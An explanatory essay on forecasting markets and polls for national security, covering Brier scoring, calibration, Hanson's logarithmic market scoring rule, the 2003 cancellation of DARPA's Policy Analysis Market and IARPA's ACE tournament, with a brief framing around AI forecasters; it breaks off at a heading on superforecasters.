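# Lessons from government forecasting markets for using AI forecasters in national security decisions

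## What is a forecasting market, and how are its forecasts scored?

A forecasting market, more commonly called a prediction market, is a market in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract might pay $1 if two countries sign a ceasefire before 1 July, and nothing if they do not. People who think a ceasefire is likely buy the contract, people who think it is unlikely sell it, and the price at which they trade serves as a probability. Google and Microsoft have tried such markets among their own staff. The CIA and British intelligence analysts have tried them too, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026).

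Two American agencies did the most to bring forecasting markets into national security. In 2003, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the Pentagon, planned a market in Middle East political events called the Policy Analysis Market (PAM). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2011 to 2015. AI forecasters are a more recent source of probabilities. An AI forecaster is a system built on a language model that searches for evidence and returns a probability for a stated event. Markets also produce probabilities, so the same methods of reading and scoring apply to both.

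Governments have two reasons to want such numbers. The first is that knowledge is scattered. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of seasonal influenza, where doctors, laboratory staff, pharmacists and sick people each have some of the relevant information, much of it never written down. Similarly, a trade official, a linguist and a regional economist may each know something relevant to a possible coup, but nobody has the job of combining what they know into a single number.

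The other reason is that markets encourage candour. An analyst who doubts an agency's agreed view has little to gain by saying so, and experts can gain politically from what they predict, as Hahn and Tetlock (2006) remark about terrorism in *Information Markets*. A market rewards whoever turns out to be right, whatever their rank, and an anonymous market lets people disagree without having to argue with their superiors.

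### From price to probability

On 16 October 2004, a contract paying $1 if John Kerry won the American presidential election cost $0.39 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that the University of Iowa runs for teaching and research. Hahn and Tetlock read this as a 39% chance that he would win. Someone who put Kerry's chance at 50% would expect the contract to be worth 50 cents on average and should buy it, which pushes the price up. Someone who put his chance at 30% should sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles when nobody wants to push it further.

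Researchers disagree about whether the resting price can be read as a probability. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed a market in which traders care only about their average winnings and stake their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. The price in that market equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies, rather than the traders' average belief. Manski gives the example of a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in early October 2002. Under these assumptions, that price means three quarters of the traders put the chance above 75%, and their average belief could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

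Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is an extreme case, because few people bet everything they have on a modest disagreement. They assumed a standard degree of caution, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a trader. A trader's stake then grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price, and the price exactly equals the average belief. With other degrees of caution, and beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, the price typically stayed within one percentage point of the average belief.

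The reply seems right for ordinary markets, except that if rich traders hold different beliefs from poor ones, the average of their beliefs is weighted by wealth. This weighting may help if people got rich by forecasting well, but it is less desirable if their money came from elsewhere.

### Prediction polls and the Brier score

In a prediction poll, forecasters state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and a formula combines them into one, a step called aggregation. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 10%, a plain average gives 25%. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes more elaborate formulas that give extra weight to people with good records. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives a score.

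A poll also shows how much forecasters disagree, which a market price does not. A price of fifty cents may mean that every trader thinks the event has a 50% chance, or that half of them are nearly sure it will happen and the other half are nearly sure it won't. An official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would want to know which, and if the traders were split, would probably ask each side what they had seen. This is partly why Manski recommended asking people directly for their probabilities.

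Markets and polls both need a resolution source, meaning the document, dataset or body that decides whether the event counts as having happened. "Unrest in the capital" is too vague to resolve, so a question might instead specify "at least 25 deaths in the capital in a named conflict database by 31 December".

The usual score is the work of Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a way of marking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

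Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% would worsen it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would worsen it to 0.25. In general, reporting *f* while believing *p* worsens the expected score by (*f* − *p*)², which is smallest when the two are equal. A score with this property is called "proper".

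Published Brier scores come on two scales, which causes confusion. The original version, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. The 70% forecast then scores 0.09 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no", or 0.18 in total, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Atanasov and colleagues use this version for the IARPA tournament. For yes-or-no questions, halving a tournament score converts it to the simpler scale, so 0.20 becomes 0.10. Always guessing 50% scores 0.50 on the tournament scale.

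A Brier score means little without a comparison. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the larger scale. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. The difference between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill. On a question such as whether a stable government will fall this month, "no" is nearly always right, so a tiny Brier score may show only that the question was easy.

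### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome.

Brier published an early check of this kind, on 85 forecasts of rain. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasters had some ability to tell when rain was likely. But rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Such forecasts are still useful, because a reader who knows the record can read "80%" as about 50%.

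Market prices also need adjusting before they can be read as probabilities, and the right adjustment depends on the subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades up to the end of 2025 on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big public exchanges. On Kalshi, political contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69% of the time. Political prices were too close to 50 cents on both exchanges. The cause is less clear, and Le does not treat the pattern as proof of any particular explanation. Before reading a geopolitical price as a probability, it helps to check how often similar contracts have paid out at that price.

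A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. If 30 of 100 possible events will happen, a forecaster who says 30% for all of them is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21 on the simple scale, but gives no help in telling the events apart. Another forecaster gives 10% to 50 of the events, of which five happen, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.17. Statisticians call the ability to separate more likely events from less likely ones discrimination, and the Brier score combines it with calibration.

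Calibration is hard to check for rare events, which are the ones security officials worry about most. If 100 events each have a 5% chance, anywhere from three to seven of them will commonly happen. A record of 100 such forecasts is therefore too short to show whether the events a forecaster rates at 5% actually happen 5% or 7% of the time.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

An ordinary market matches a buyer with a seller, and on an obscure question there may be no seller. Security questions are often obscure, and a market open only to people with clearances has few traders. Chen and Pennock add that without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a rational trader should be suspicious of anyone willing to take the other side, who may know something the trader doesn't. If everyone reasons this way, nobody trades and the market collects none of their information.

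The economist Robin Hanson's answer was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. The version that became standard is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out in full. For a yes-or-no question the program keeps count of the "yes" contracts it has sold, *q1*, and the "no" contracts, *q2*, and computes

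C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trade costs whatever it adds to *C*. The current price of a "yes" contract is

price = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

so the price rises as people buy "yes" and falls as they buy "no", and the two prices always sum to 1.

Suppose *b* = 100 and nobody has bought anything yet, so the price is 0.5 and *C* is 69.3. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 0.7, which takes 84.7 of them. *C* is now 120.4, so she has paid 51.1, or about 60 cents a contract. If the event happens, her contracts pay 84.7, a profit of 33.6. If it does not, she loses the 51.1.

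A shorter formula gives the same two results. A trader earns *b* × ln(new / old), where old and new are the prices, before and after her trade, of the outcome that occurs. Here that is 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 33.6 if the event happens, and 100 × ln(0.3/0.5) = −51.1 if it does not, because the price of "no" fell from 0.5 to 0.3. This is a proper score, like Brier's, but with a logarithm in place of a square. If the trader is right that the chance is 70%, her average profit is 8.2. It would have been 6.1 if she had moved the price only to 0.6, and 5.4 if she had moved it to 0.8, so her best single trade moves the price to exactly what she believes. This holds only for a single trade. Someone who can trade again later may do better by misleading the others first and then correcting the price.

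The sponsor pays the traders' net winnings. Each trader in effect buys out the previous one, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the starting and final prices. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 0.5, that cost cannot exceed *b* × ln 2, which is 69.3 in the example, however many people trade.

Chen and Pennock call choosing *b* "more art than science". A larger *b* keeps a modest purchase from swinging the price, but it also makes the price slower to respond and increases the market maker's possible loss. In the markets that Atanasov and colleagues studied, *b* was 250, and buying 100 contracts moved a new market from 50% to about 60%. With *b* at 100, the same purchase would have moved it to 73%.

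### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some other event or action occurs. A minister deciding whether to send peacekeepers, for example, wants the chance that a ceasefire will hold if they are sent and the chance that it will hold if they are not. A plain forecast gives only the overall chance that it will hold.

A conditional forecast can be calculated by dividing one ordinary forecast by another. If there is a 40% chance that peacekeepers deploy, and a 12% chance that they deploy and the ceasefire holds, then the chance that it holds if they deploy is 12/40, or 30%. A market can also offer a conditional bet directly. A trader who buys "holds, if they deploy" at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the peacekeepers deploy and the ceasefire holds, loses the 30 cents if they deploy and it fails, and gets the 30 cents back if they never deploy. Hanson proved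 that under the logarithmic rule, an expert on ceasefires can make such a bet without changing the market's estimate of the chance of deployment. With three or more possible outcomes, no other rule of this type has this property.

The minister should still be careful with the answer, because governments tend to send peacekeepers where a truce is already shaky. A low figure "given deployment" may therefore reflect the state of the truce rather than any harm the peacekeepers do. Hahn and Tetlock list this confusion of correlation with cause among the unsolved problems in designing such markets.

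### The decision threshold

A probability does not by itself tell anyone what to do. For that an official needs a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is worth its cost. In the simplest case it is

threshold = cost of acting / loss that acting would avert

Suppose closing an embassy for a week costs 10, in whatever unit the ministry uses, and would avert a loss of 100 if an attack came. The ministry should close the embassy if the chance of attack is above 10%, which is the cost of closing divided by the loss averted. At a 12% chance, staying open costs 12 on average, against 10 for closing, so the ministry should close. At 8% it should stay open. Weather forecasters use the same rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* recommends taking precautions above a probability of 0.1 when they cost a tenth of the loss. Only the avoidable part of the loss counts. If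 closing the embassy would prevent only half the damage, because the attackers would destroy the building anyway, the averted loss is 50 and the threshold doubles to 20%.

Thresholds for security decisions are often this low, because precautions usually do much less harm than the disasters they prevent. With a low threshold, the Brier score can mislead by penalizing a harmless error more than one that changes the decision. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 60% and the forecast is 40%. The error adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score but doesn't change the decision, because both figures are far above the 10% threshold. If the true chance is 15% and the forecast is 5%, the error adds only 0.01, but it keeps the embassy open when it should have closed.

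## What was the Policy Analysis Market, and why was it cancelled within a day?

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was a plan to let the public trade small sums on the political, military and economic prospects of eight Middle Eastern countries, so that American officials could use the prices as forecasts. Two senators denounced it on Monday 28 July 2003, and DARPA dropped it the next day, three days before traders were due to start registering.

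Much of the detail about the market's design comes from *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, a history by Robin Hanson, who helped design the market and devised the logarithmic market scoring rule. Hanson clearly regards the cancellation as a mistake, so his account needs checking against transcripts of the senators' remarks.

### Who built it

In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran the quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to pay for research on prediction markets. These markets had already forecast elections, printer sales and the weather better than rival methods, and DARPA wanted to see whether they would work on its problems. In December 2001 two small firms won grants. Neoteric Technologies, which worked with the University of Iowa, had not chosen its market topics when the programme ended. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech professor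 John Ledyard, worked with Hanson and David Porter at George Mason University, and its project became PAM. Each firm received $100,000 for the first six months and later a further grant, planned at $750,000 over two years. DARPA eventually named the whole programme FutureMAP, for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction.

In 2002 DARPA put FutureMAP into its new Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and Reagan's former national security adviser, whom most of Washington associated with the Iran-Contra scandal. The same office ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for patterns of terrorist activity.

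Net Exchange had hoped to cover instability around the world. But the Economist Intelligence Unit, which it chose to judge how much instability each country had actually had, charged a high price, so the team cut its list to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey.

### What people would have traded

For each quarter, traders would have forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with American military activity and financial involvement there. With eight countries, that would have made 40 markets a quarter. A few other markets would have covered American GDP, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. Robert Looney, an economist at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructed the rest of the design from the project's website in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (2004).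 He reports that the team also planned to add contracts on single events as situations arose, such as American recognition of Palestine in the first quarter of 2005.

The designers cared most about combinations. They wanted traders to forecast how pulling American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect the neighbours, and what it would all do to the price of oil. The website illustrated the method with two questions: whether the Jordanian monarchy would fall, and whether the Iraqi regime would survive the first month of a war. Looney reproduces the sample prices, in dollars:

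| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy falls | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy survives | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The overall chance of an overthrow in Jordan is 35%. That chance is 60% (0.30/0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives the month and 10% (0.05/0.50) if it falls. A conditional bet would have let a trader back that connection without predicting the outcome of the war.

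Combinations are hard to trade because they multiply the number of prices and leave very few buyers and sellers for each. In the team's first trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made about a dozen trades in total, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested an automated market maker in the laboratory, where six traders had five minutes to set the 255 prices needed to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker gave more accurate prices than the other mechanisms the team tried.

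According to Hanson, the team limited each bet to a few tens of dollars because it had budgeted only $50,000 for the market maker's losses. Looney gives the limit as $100.

Hanson's team considered running the market inside the government. It decided against this because transferring money between agencies on the outcome of a bet raised legal problems, and because no single agency was keen enough to take it on. The team instead planned a public market that anyone could join by choosing a username and password and depositing money. DARPA would not see the traders' identities or funds.

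According to the website, registration would open on 1 August and trading on 1 October, with room for 1,000 traders at first and at least 10,000 by January. By late July the real plan was smaller, because the Senate had voted to cut off the office's funding. Registration would still open on 1 August, but only for 100 testers, who would start on 1 September with $100 each from the project. The public could not join until 1 January 2004.

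### 28 and 29 July 2003

Democratic Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota held their press conference on the Monday morning as part of a joint campaign against government waste. They handed out pages from the PAM website. One page had a sample trading screen in the background, where Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, had put some colourful examples, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the King of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack.

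According to the transcript *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". Wyden told reporters that the senators were relying on the website alone, and they referred several questions about how the market would operate to DARPA. Later that day, Dorgan repeated the attack in a Senate floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), and threatened to end the project through the budget if the Pentagon did not cancel it.

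When Roll Call published *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) that day, a DARPA spokesman was still working on a reply to the senators' letter. The Pentagon took the sample screen off the website (a couple of hours after the press conference, according to Dorgan), which made it look as though the Pentagon had something to hide. ABC's evening news carried the story that night.

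On Tuesday morning the front page of the *New York Times* carried the headline "Pentagon Prepares A Futures Market On Terror Attacks". Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, raised the article on the Senate floor and asked the administration to apologise to the families of the victims of September 11 (Congressional Record, *Trading in Death*, 2003).

The decisive move came from John Warner, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) quotes him as saying, "I just got off the phone with the head of DARPA", while he presided over a hearing on two military nominations. He added that the two had agreed to stop the project. According to the wire stories listed in Hanson's *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, Dow Jones reported Warner's announcement at 11:26 a.m. Washington time. Reuters reported the cancellation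 at 12:19 p.m., citing Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, about a day after the press conference.

DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, officially announced the cancellation the same day. His notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), listed some "daunting technical and market challenges": whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. Tether wrote that "in light of the recent concerns" it no longer made sense to continue. Both questions were serious, but DARPA had known about them before Monday, and Net Exchange had been running laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start.

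That afternoon the senators spoke to the press again and asked for dismissals. Dorgan had found another sample contract, on the number of American military deaths, and reminded reporters that soldiers were dying in Iraq every day. News of Poindexter's resignation came on 31 July, and two months later the Information Awareness Office lost all its research programs.

### The objections and the replies

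Several senators objected to the plan on moral grounds. Wyden thought it wrong for a government to encourage people to make money from atrocities, and Hillary Clinton called the plan "a futures market on death". Dorgan also worried about insulting an ally. He asked how the King of Jordan would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow, and how Americans would feel if another country did the same with their leaders.

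Hanson replied in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* that "there was no intention of trading in individual terrorist attacks". The market would deal with quarterly totals for whole countries. Looney agrees that the planned markets did not officially include assassinations, and the senators were wrong on this point.

The senators had some excuse for thinking that the market would take bets on terrorist attacks. In a report to Congress of 20 May, quoted by Roll Call, DARPA said it would set up one contract paying $1 if an attack took place and another paying $1 if there was no attack. Even the cancellation notice described the programme's purpose as predicting terrorist attacks. The totals that Hanson wanted to trade included Western deaths from terrorism and American military casualties, so a trader could still have profited from a quarter with many deaths. The website also had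 room for contracts on single events. Hanson later defended even the kind of market that the senators had imagined. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005), a blog post, describes an essay in which he argued that markets might reveal something about terrorists' likely methods and targets. Peter thought that markets would be far more useful for predicting how changes in the homeland security budget would affect the harm that terrorists do.

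The reply corrects a mistake about PAM but leaves the moral question largely unanswered. A better answer is that people already profit from disasters. Oil traders gain when a war looks likely, and nobody proposes to close the oil market. But the oil market exists to buy and sell oil, and no government set it up so that citizens could bet on wars. Small bets or good forecasts will not persuade someone who thinks the state should not invite people to gain from deaths. Dorgan's point about Jordan is also hard to answer. Deleting the overthrow contract would have left a quarterly price for political instability in Jordan, paid for by the Pentagon and open to anyone. Intelligence agencies routinely make such estimates but don't publish them. This part of the objection would apply equally to a published AI forecast, even though no traders would profit from it.

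The fear that terrorists would cash in was the weakest objection. Daschle asked how long it would take before traders brought about the events they had bet on. Suppose a plotter against the King of Jordan had bought $100 worth of contracts at 23 cents, the price Daschle read out from the sample screen. That is 434 contracts and a profit of about $334 if the king fell, or less in practice, because the purchases would have pushed the price up. A group could have opened many accounts, but its winnings would have had to come from other small traders and from a subsidy of $50,000 spread over more than a hundred markets. Looney points out that the American stock market fell 4.9% after the attacks of September 2001. Anyone who knew about them in advance could have made vastly more there. (Today's private markets in war allow far larger stakes than PAM did, so this defence does not cover them.)

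Wyden also worried that terrorists would trade to mislead the authorities, and the small stakes don't rule that out. Low limits make it hard to profit, but they also make the market thin, so a small amount of money may move prices a lot. Looney thinks wise investors check rumours and foolish ones soon run out of money, but that seems too optimistic for a market where nobody can lose more than a small deposit.

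Low limits also give honest experts less reason to take part. If 10,000 people had traded, the $50,000 subsidy would have averaged $5 each. Few specialists on the Syrian army would have spent an evening trading for that, though some might have done so for the satisfaction of being right.

Wyden and Dorgan doubted that the market would produce good forecasts. Wyden called the evidence for predicting the future with markets "pretty sketchy at best", and doubted that the country had 10,000 experts on the Middle East. Dorgan thought that no betting system could replace real intelligence work. The designers could point to the record of markets in forecasting elections and sales, but nobody had shown that markets could forecast coups and wars as well. Because the experiment was meant to test this, these doubts were a reasonable basis for predicting that it would fail, but a poor reason not to run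 it.

DARPA had made things worse by overselling the market. Its website carried a chart headed "predicting hostilities", which Dorgan read as a claim that markets did better than analysts' reports. Looney traces this confidence to the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices quickly absorb all available information, and notes that economists had been losing faith in the theory for twenty years. The two space shuttle disasters show that markets can identify a cause quickly but can also point to the wrong one. After *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors almost at once singled out Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, months before the official inquiry did. After *Columbia* was lost in 2003, shares in the company that then owned Thiokol fell by about 11.66%, while Lockheed Martin's fell by only about 3%. Attention soon moved to foam insulation on a fuel tank that Lockheed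 had made. Investors may have been remembering the earlier accident.

Looney concludes that PAM would have worked best on broad questions, such as the growth of the Saudi economy outside oil, and much less well on imminent threats, where there is little hard information and traders tend to follow one another. This seems right, and it was awkward for DARPA, which had presented the project to Congress as a way to predict attacks. Looney dismisses two other doubts as straw men, since PAM was unlikely to offer contracts on massacres or assassinations. The first was that traders would not trust such contracts because the public would never let the government pay out on a winning bet about a massacre. The second was that any rise in the price of an assassination contract would prompt more protection for the target, which would bring the price back down. The second doubt deserves a fuller answer,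 because officials also respond to warnings of riots and invasions, and DARPA's own notice raised the problem.

The press conference was officially about waste, but the senators' figures covered two different budgets. Wyden said that DARPA had spent $600,000 on PAM and planned to spend about $149,000 more. The $8 million he and others kept citing was a request for the whole FutureMAP programme over the next two years, which Congress had not granted. Daschle nevertheless told the Senate that the $8 million was for creating a website. About $750,000 was cheap for an experiment in forecasting wars. Spending $8 million would have required better evidence than a classroom trial with a dozen trades, but a pilot was the obvious way to get that evidence.

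The senators also missed that taxpayers would have covered part of the winnings through a subsidised market maker, which would have helped their case. The designers meant the subsidy to buy information. Wyden instead told reporters that losers would fund winners, as in any bet, and that there was no sign of the government paying anyone.

There were also practical doubts about PAM. Dorgan asked whether the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would regulate the market and whether state gambling laws would apply, but did not know the answers. In the comments on a post by the economics site Econlib (2005), a reader who used several betting exchanges argued that PAM's website was just five static pages and showed no rules for settling disputes or holding deposits. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and had been a month away from its first 100 users. PAM might well have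 opened late, as pilots often do.

### Why nobody saved it

Hanson blames the "unfortunate examples used on the Web site". *a good idea killed by bad pr*, a piece on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, similarly argues that few people would have objected if the Pentagon had presented the project as a market in political and economic indicators. Much of this explanation seems right, since opponents could not have used a quarterly index of Turkish economic growth to attack the project at a press conference. The association with terrorism also lasted. A year later, *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004), an article by two Princeton political scientists, still described the project as one that would let investors bet on events "including terrorist attacks".

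But the examples can't be the whole explanation, because the project was already public. Hanson's other list, *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, includes a television interview from 14 March 2003 titled "Trading war futures" and a trade paper article from three days later, "Project Seeks Terror Clues in Marts". Neither started a scandal, though both outlets were for people interested in finance, few of whom were likely to be shocked by a new kind of futures contract.

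By July, Wyden had a political reason to look for something shocking. He had spent months fighting Total Information Awareness (TIA) and had written a law that barred the Pentagon from deploying it without congressional approval. The Senate had voted to remove all funding for Poindexter's office, including FutureMAP, but the House had not, and a joint committee was about to settle the difference. Wyden said openly on 28 July that the aim was to win that argument. In *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003), released the next day, he called the cancellation "another step toward shutting down the entire TIA program". After Poindexter resigned, the two senators issued another statement that hardly mentioned the market and again called for an end to the surveillance programme.

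On this view, PAM gave critics a convenient argument against the other programmes in its office. This was bad luck as well as bad judgement, since Foster had started the research before Poindexter arrived at DARPA, and the market had nothing to do with searching Americans' records. A less provocative website would probably have delayed the cancellation by only a few months. If the Senate prevailed in the joint committee, FutureMAP would lose its funding along with the rest of the office, and the whole office was defunded that autumn.

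The best explanation for the speed of the cancellation is that the project had no allies in government. The team had looked for an agency that wanted the forecasts and had not found one, so no general or intelligence chief had a reason to defend it. DARPA had not prepared Congress either. Wyden had met Tether twice about the office's work without hearing any specifics about the market, and said that a written request for more details had gone unanswered. An Associated Press headline on 30 July read "GOP senators said they had few clues about terror market plans". Because even the administration's own party knew so little, one phone call from Warner was enough to get the market cancelled. Hanson complains that in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusation was true or whether it could drop the offending parts. That is a fair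 criticism of Congress, but DARPA knew the answers and, as Hanson also notes, said nothing. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist who thought well of such markets, told Nextgov that the agency had been "politically naive".

The moral objection also helps explain the cancellation. It seems to have been sincere, and people in both parties shared it. With a sponsor and a better website, PAM might have survived as a market in economic growth and military budgets. It is much harder to imagine any sponsor standing up in the Senate in 2003 to defend the contract on American military casualties while American soldiers were dying in Iraq.

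### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson later tried to measure whether the critics had known what they were talking about. As Econlib reports, he took 396 pieces of media coverage and had independent raters score how favourable each was to the market on a seven-point scale. He then compared the scores with six signs that a piece was well informed:

- it mentioned somebody with firsthand knowledge of the project
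- it appeared longer after the initial storm
- it was longer
- it was written as news and not as opinion
- the periodical was more prestigious
- the periodical came out less often, as a monthly does compared with a daily

All six were associated with a more favourable view of the market. Hanson concluded that informed opinion had favoured it and that policy had followed uninformed opinion.

The headlines on his lists fit the pattern. On 30 July the *Detroit Free Press* ran "Terrorism Bets: Stupid pentagon plan makes its way to the trash". By late August *Business Week* ran "Betting on Terror: PR Disaster, Intriguing Idea".

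Hanson both designed the market and chose the signs of being informed. The independent raters guard against bias in the scoring but not in that choice. The first sign, quoting someone with firsthand knowledge, is the most doubtful because many of those people were the designers themselves. An article that quoted a designer would contain a defence of the project whether or not the journalist understood it better. The timing can also be explained another way, since critics have little reason to write again about a cancelled project, while a magazine looking for something new to say will be drawn to the opposite view. One reader of the Econlib post suggested that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. The signs also overlap, since monthly magazines publish later and at greater length than newspapers, so six signs that agree are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

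The study makes it likely that the first reports misdescribed the project and that better reporting improved its image, but it can't show that the informed writers were right about the ethics. Knowing that the market would trade in quarterly totals could help a journalist assess Wyden's charge, but not decide whether the Pentagon should put a public price on an ally's stability.

### A market behind closed doors

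Looney expected the idea to return in some restricted form and sketched one possible version. Public betting sites would supply background forecasts on matters that outsiders know about. Government analysts, perhaps with a few selected academics and business people, would then trade on the sensitive questions in a closed market run across several agencies.

Looney's example was American aid to Pakistan. Public traders would bet on changes in corruption and similar conditions, and their prices would feed into forecasts of things such as economic freedom and the spread of religious schools. Trading would then move to a secure site, where experts would bet on how well particular kinds of aid would work. The results would drive an index of terrorist activity that officials could watch from day to day. Having so many steps is a weakness, because an error in any of them would carry through to the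 index, and Looney does not say how anyone would check them.

Closing the market to people outside the government addresses several of the complaints of July 2003. Terrorists cannot register, foreign rulers cannot see the price of a contract on their own overthrow, and the agency running the market has some reason to defend it. It also gives up much of the outside knowledge that Hanson's team wanted. Looney admitted that a closed market would fall short of the programme's full potential, but he expected it to help agencies share information and to show which analysts were best informed.

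## What did the IARPA tournaments show about combining forecasts?

In June 2010, seven years after the Pentagon dropped PAM, IARPA began recruiting teams for ACE, a tournament to find the most accurate way of combining many people's forecasts. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (IARPA, 2010) banned money prizes for accuracy. Forecasters could win certificates, medals or pins, so nobody would profit from a coup or a massacre. The senators' main objection in 2003 had been that people could profit from such events.

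IARPA wanted human forecasts because many events intelligence agencies care about are too unusual for statistical models. It also held that a plain average of many independent forecasts beats a single expert or a committee. Researchers had found it hard to improve on the plain average or the ordinary prediction market. But Matheny (2010) pointed out in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for possible contractors, that nobody had yet tried to tune an average using detailed records on large numbers of forecasters.

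### How ACE worked

IARPA's web page for its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* programme lists George Mason University, the University of California, Berkeley, and three companies as prime contractors, though most accounts call all five university teams. Berkeley held the contract for the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led from the University of Pennsylvania.

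Each team recruited its own forecasters. IARPA gave all the teams the same questions, about 100 a year, on politics, war, economics and science, with answers due in a month to more than a year. The questions included who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012 and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The plan was to add conditional questions from the second year, such as how fast the eurozone would grow if a certain country defaulted on its debt. IARPA noted that there was almost no research on how to get conditional forecasts from people, and it later created a separate programme, FOCUS, for counterfactual questions.

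Each team submitted one combined probability per day for every open question. A team's score on a question was its average over all the days the question was open, so teams did better by being right early. For example, if an event happens on day 100, a team that forecasts 50% for 50 days and 100% after that scores 0.125 on the simple Brier scale, where lower is better. A team that switches to 100% after 10 days scores 0.025.

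The benchmark was the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate group, which the government's own evaluators were to recruit. IARPA wanted teams to beat it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third, and continued funding depended on progress.

The Good Judgment Project won easily, though accounts of the margin differ. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts its improvement over the benchmark at about 70% after two years, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the improvement at 60% and the lead over the other teams at 40%. Those figures would make the other teams about a third better than the benchmark, which does not fit the case study. The two may use different benchmarks, since Tetlock and colleagues describe theirs as untrained forecasters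 working alone within their own project. By either account, the project had passed the third-year target by the end of the second year.

According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA then stopped funding the other four teams, and the Good Judgment Project continued for two more years against control groups. The comparison between rival teams therefore rests on two years of data and partly reflects how well each team recruited forecasters. The case study reports that the other four teams had trouble finding and keeping enough forecasters because the work took about an hour a week. The Good Judgment Project had volunteers who spent dozens of hours a week for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards.

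Tetlock and colleagues credit the other teams with developing a way to spot team members who leave the work to others, and with showing that averages improve if researchers first correct each forecast for over- or underconfidence.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

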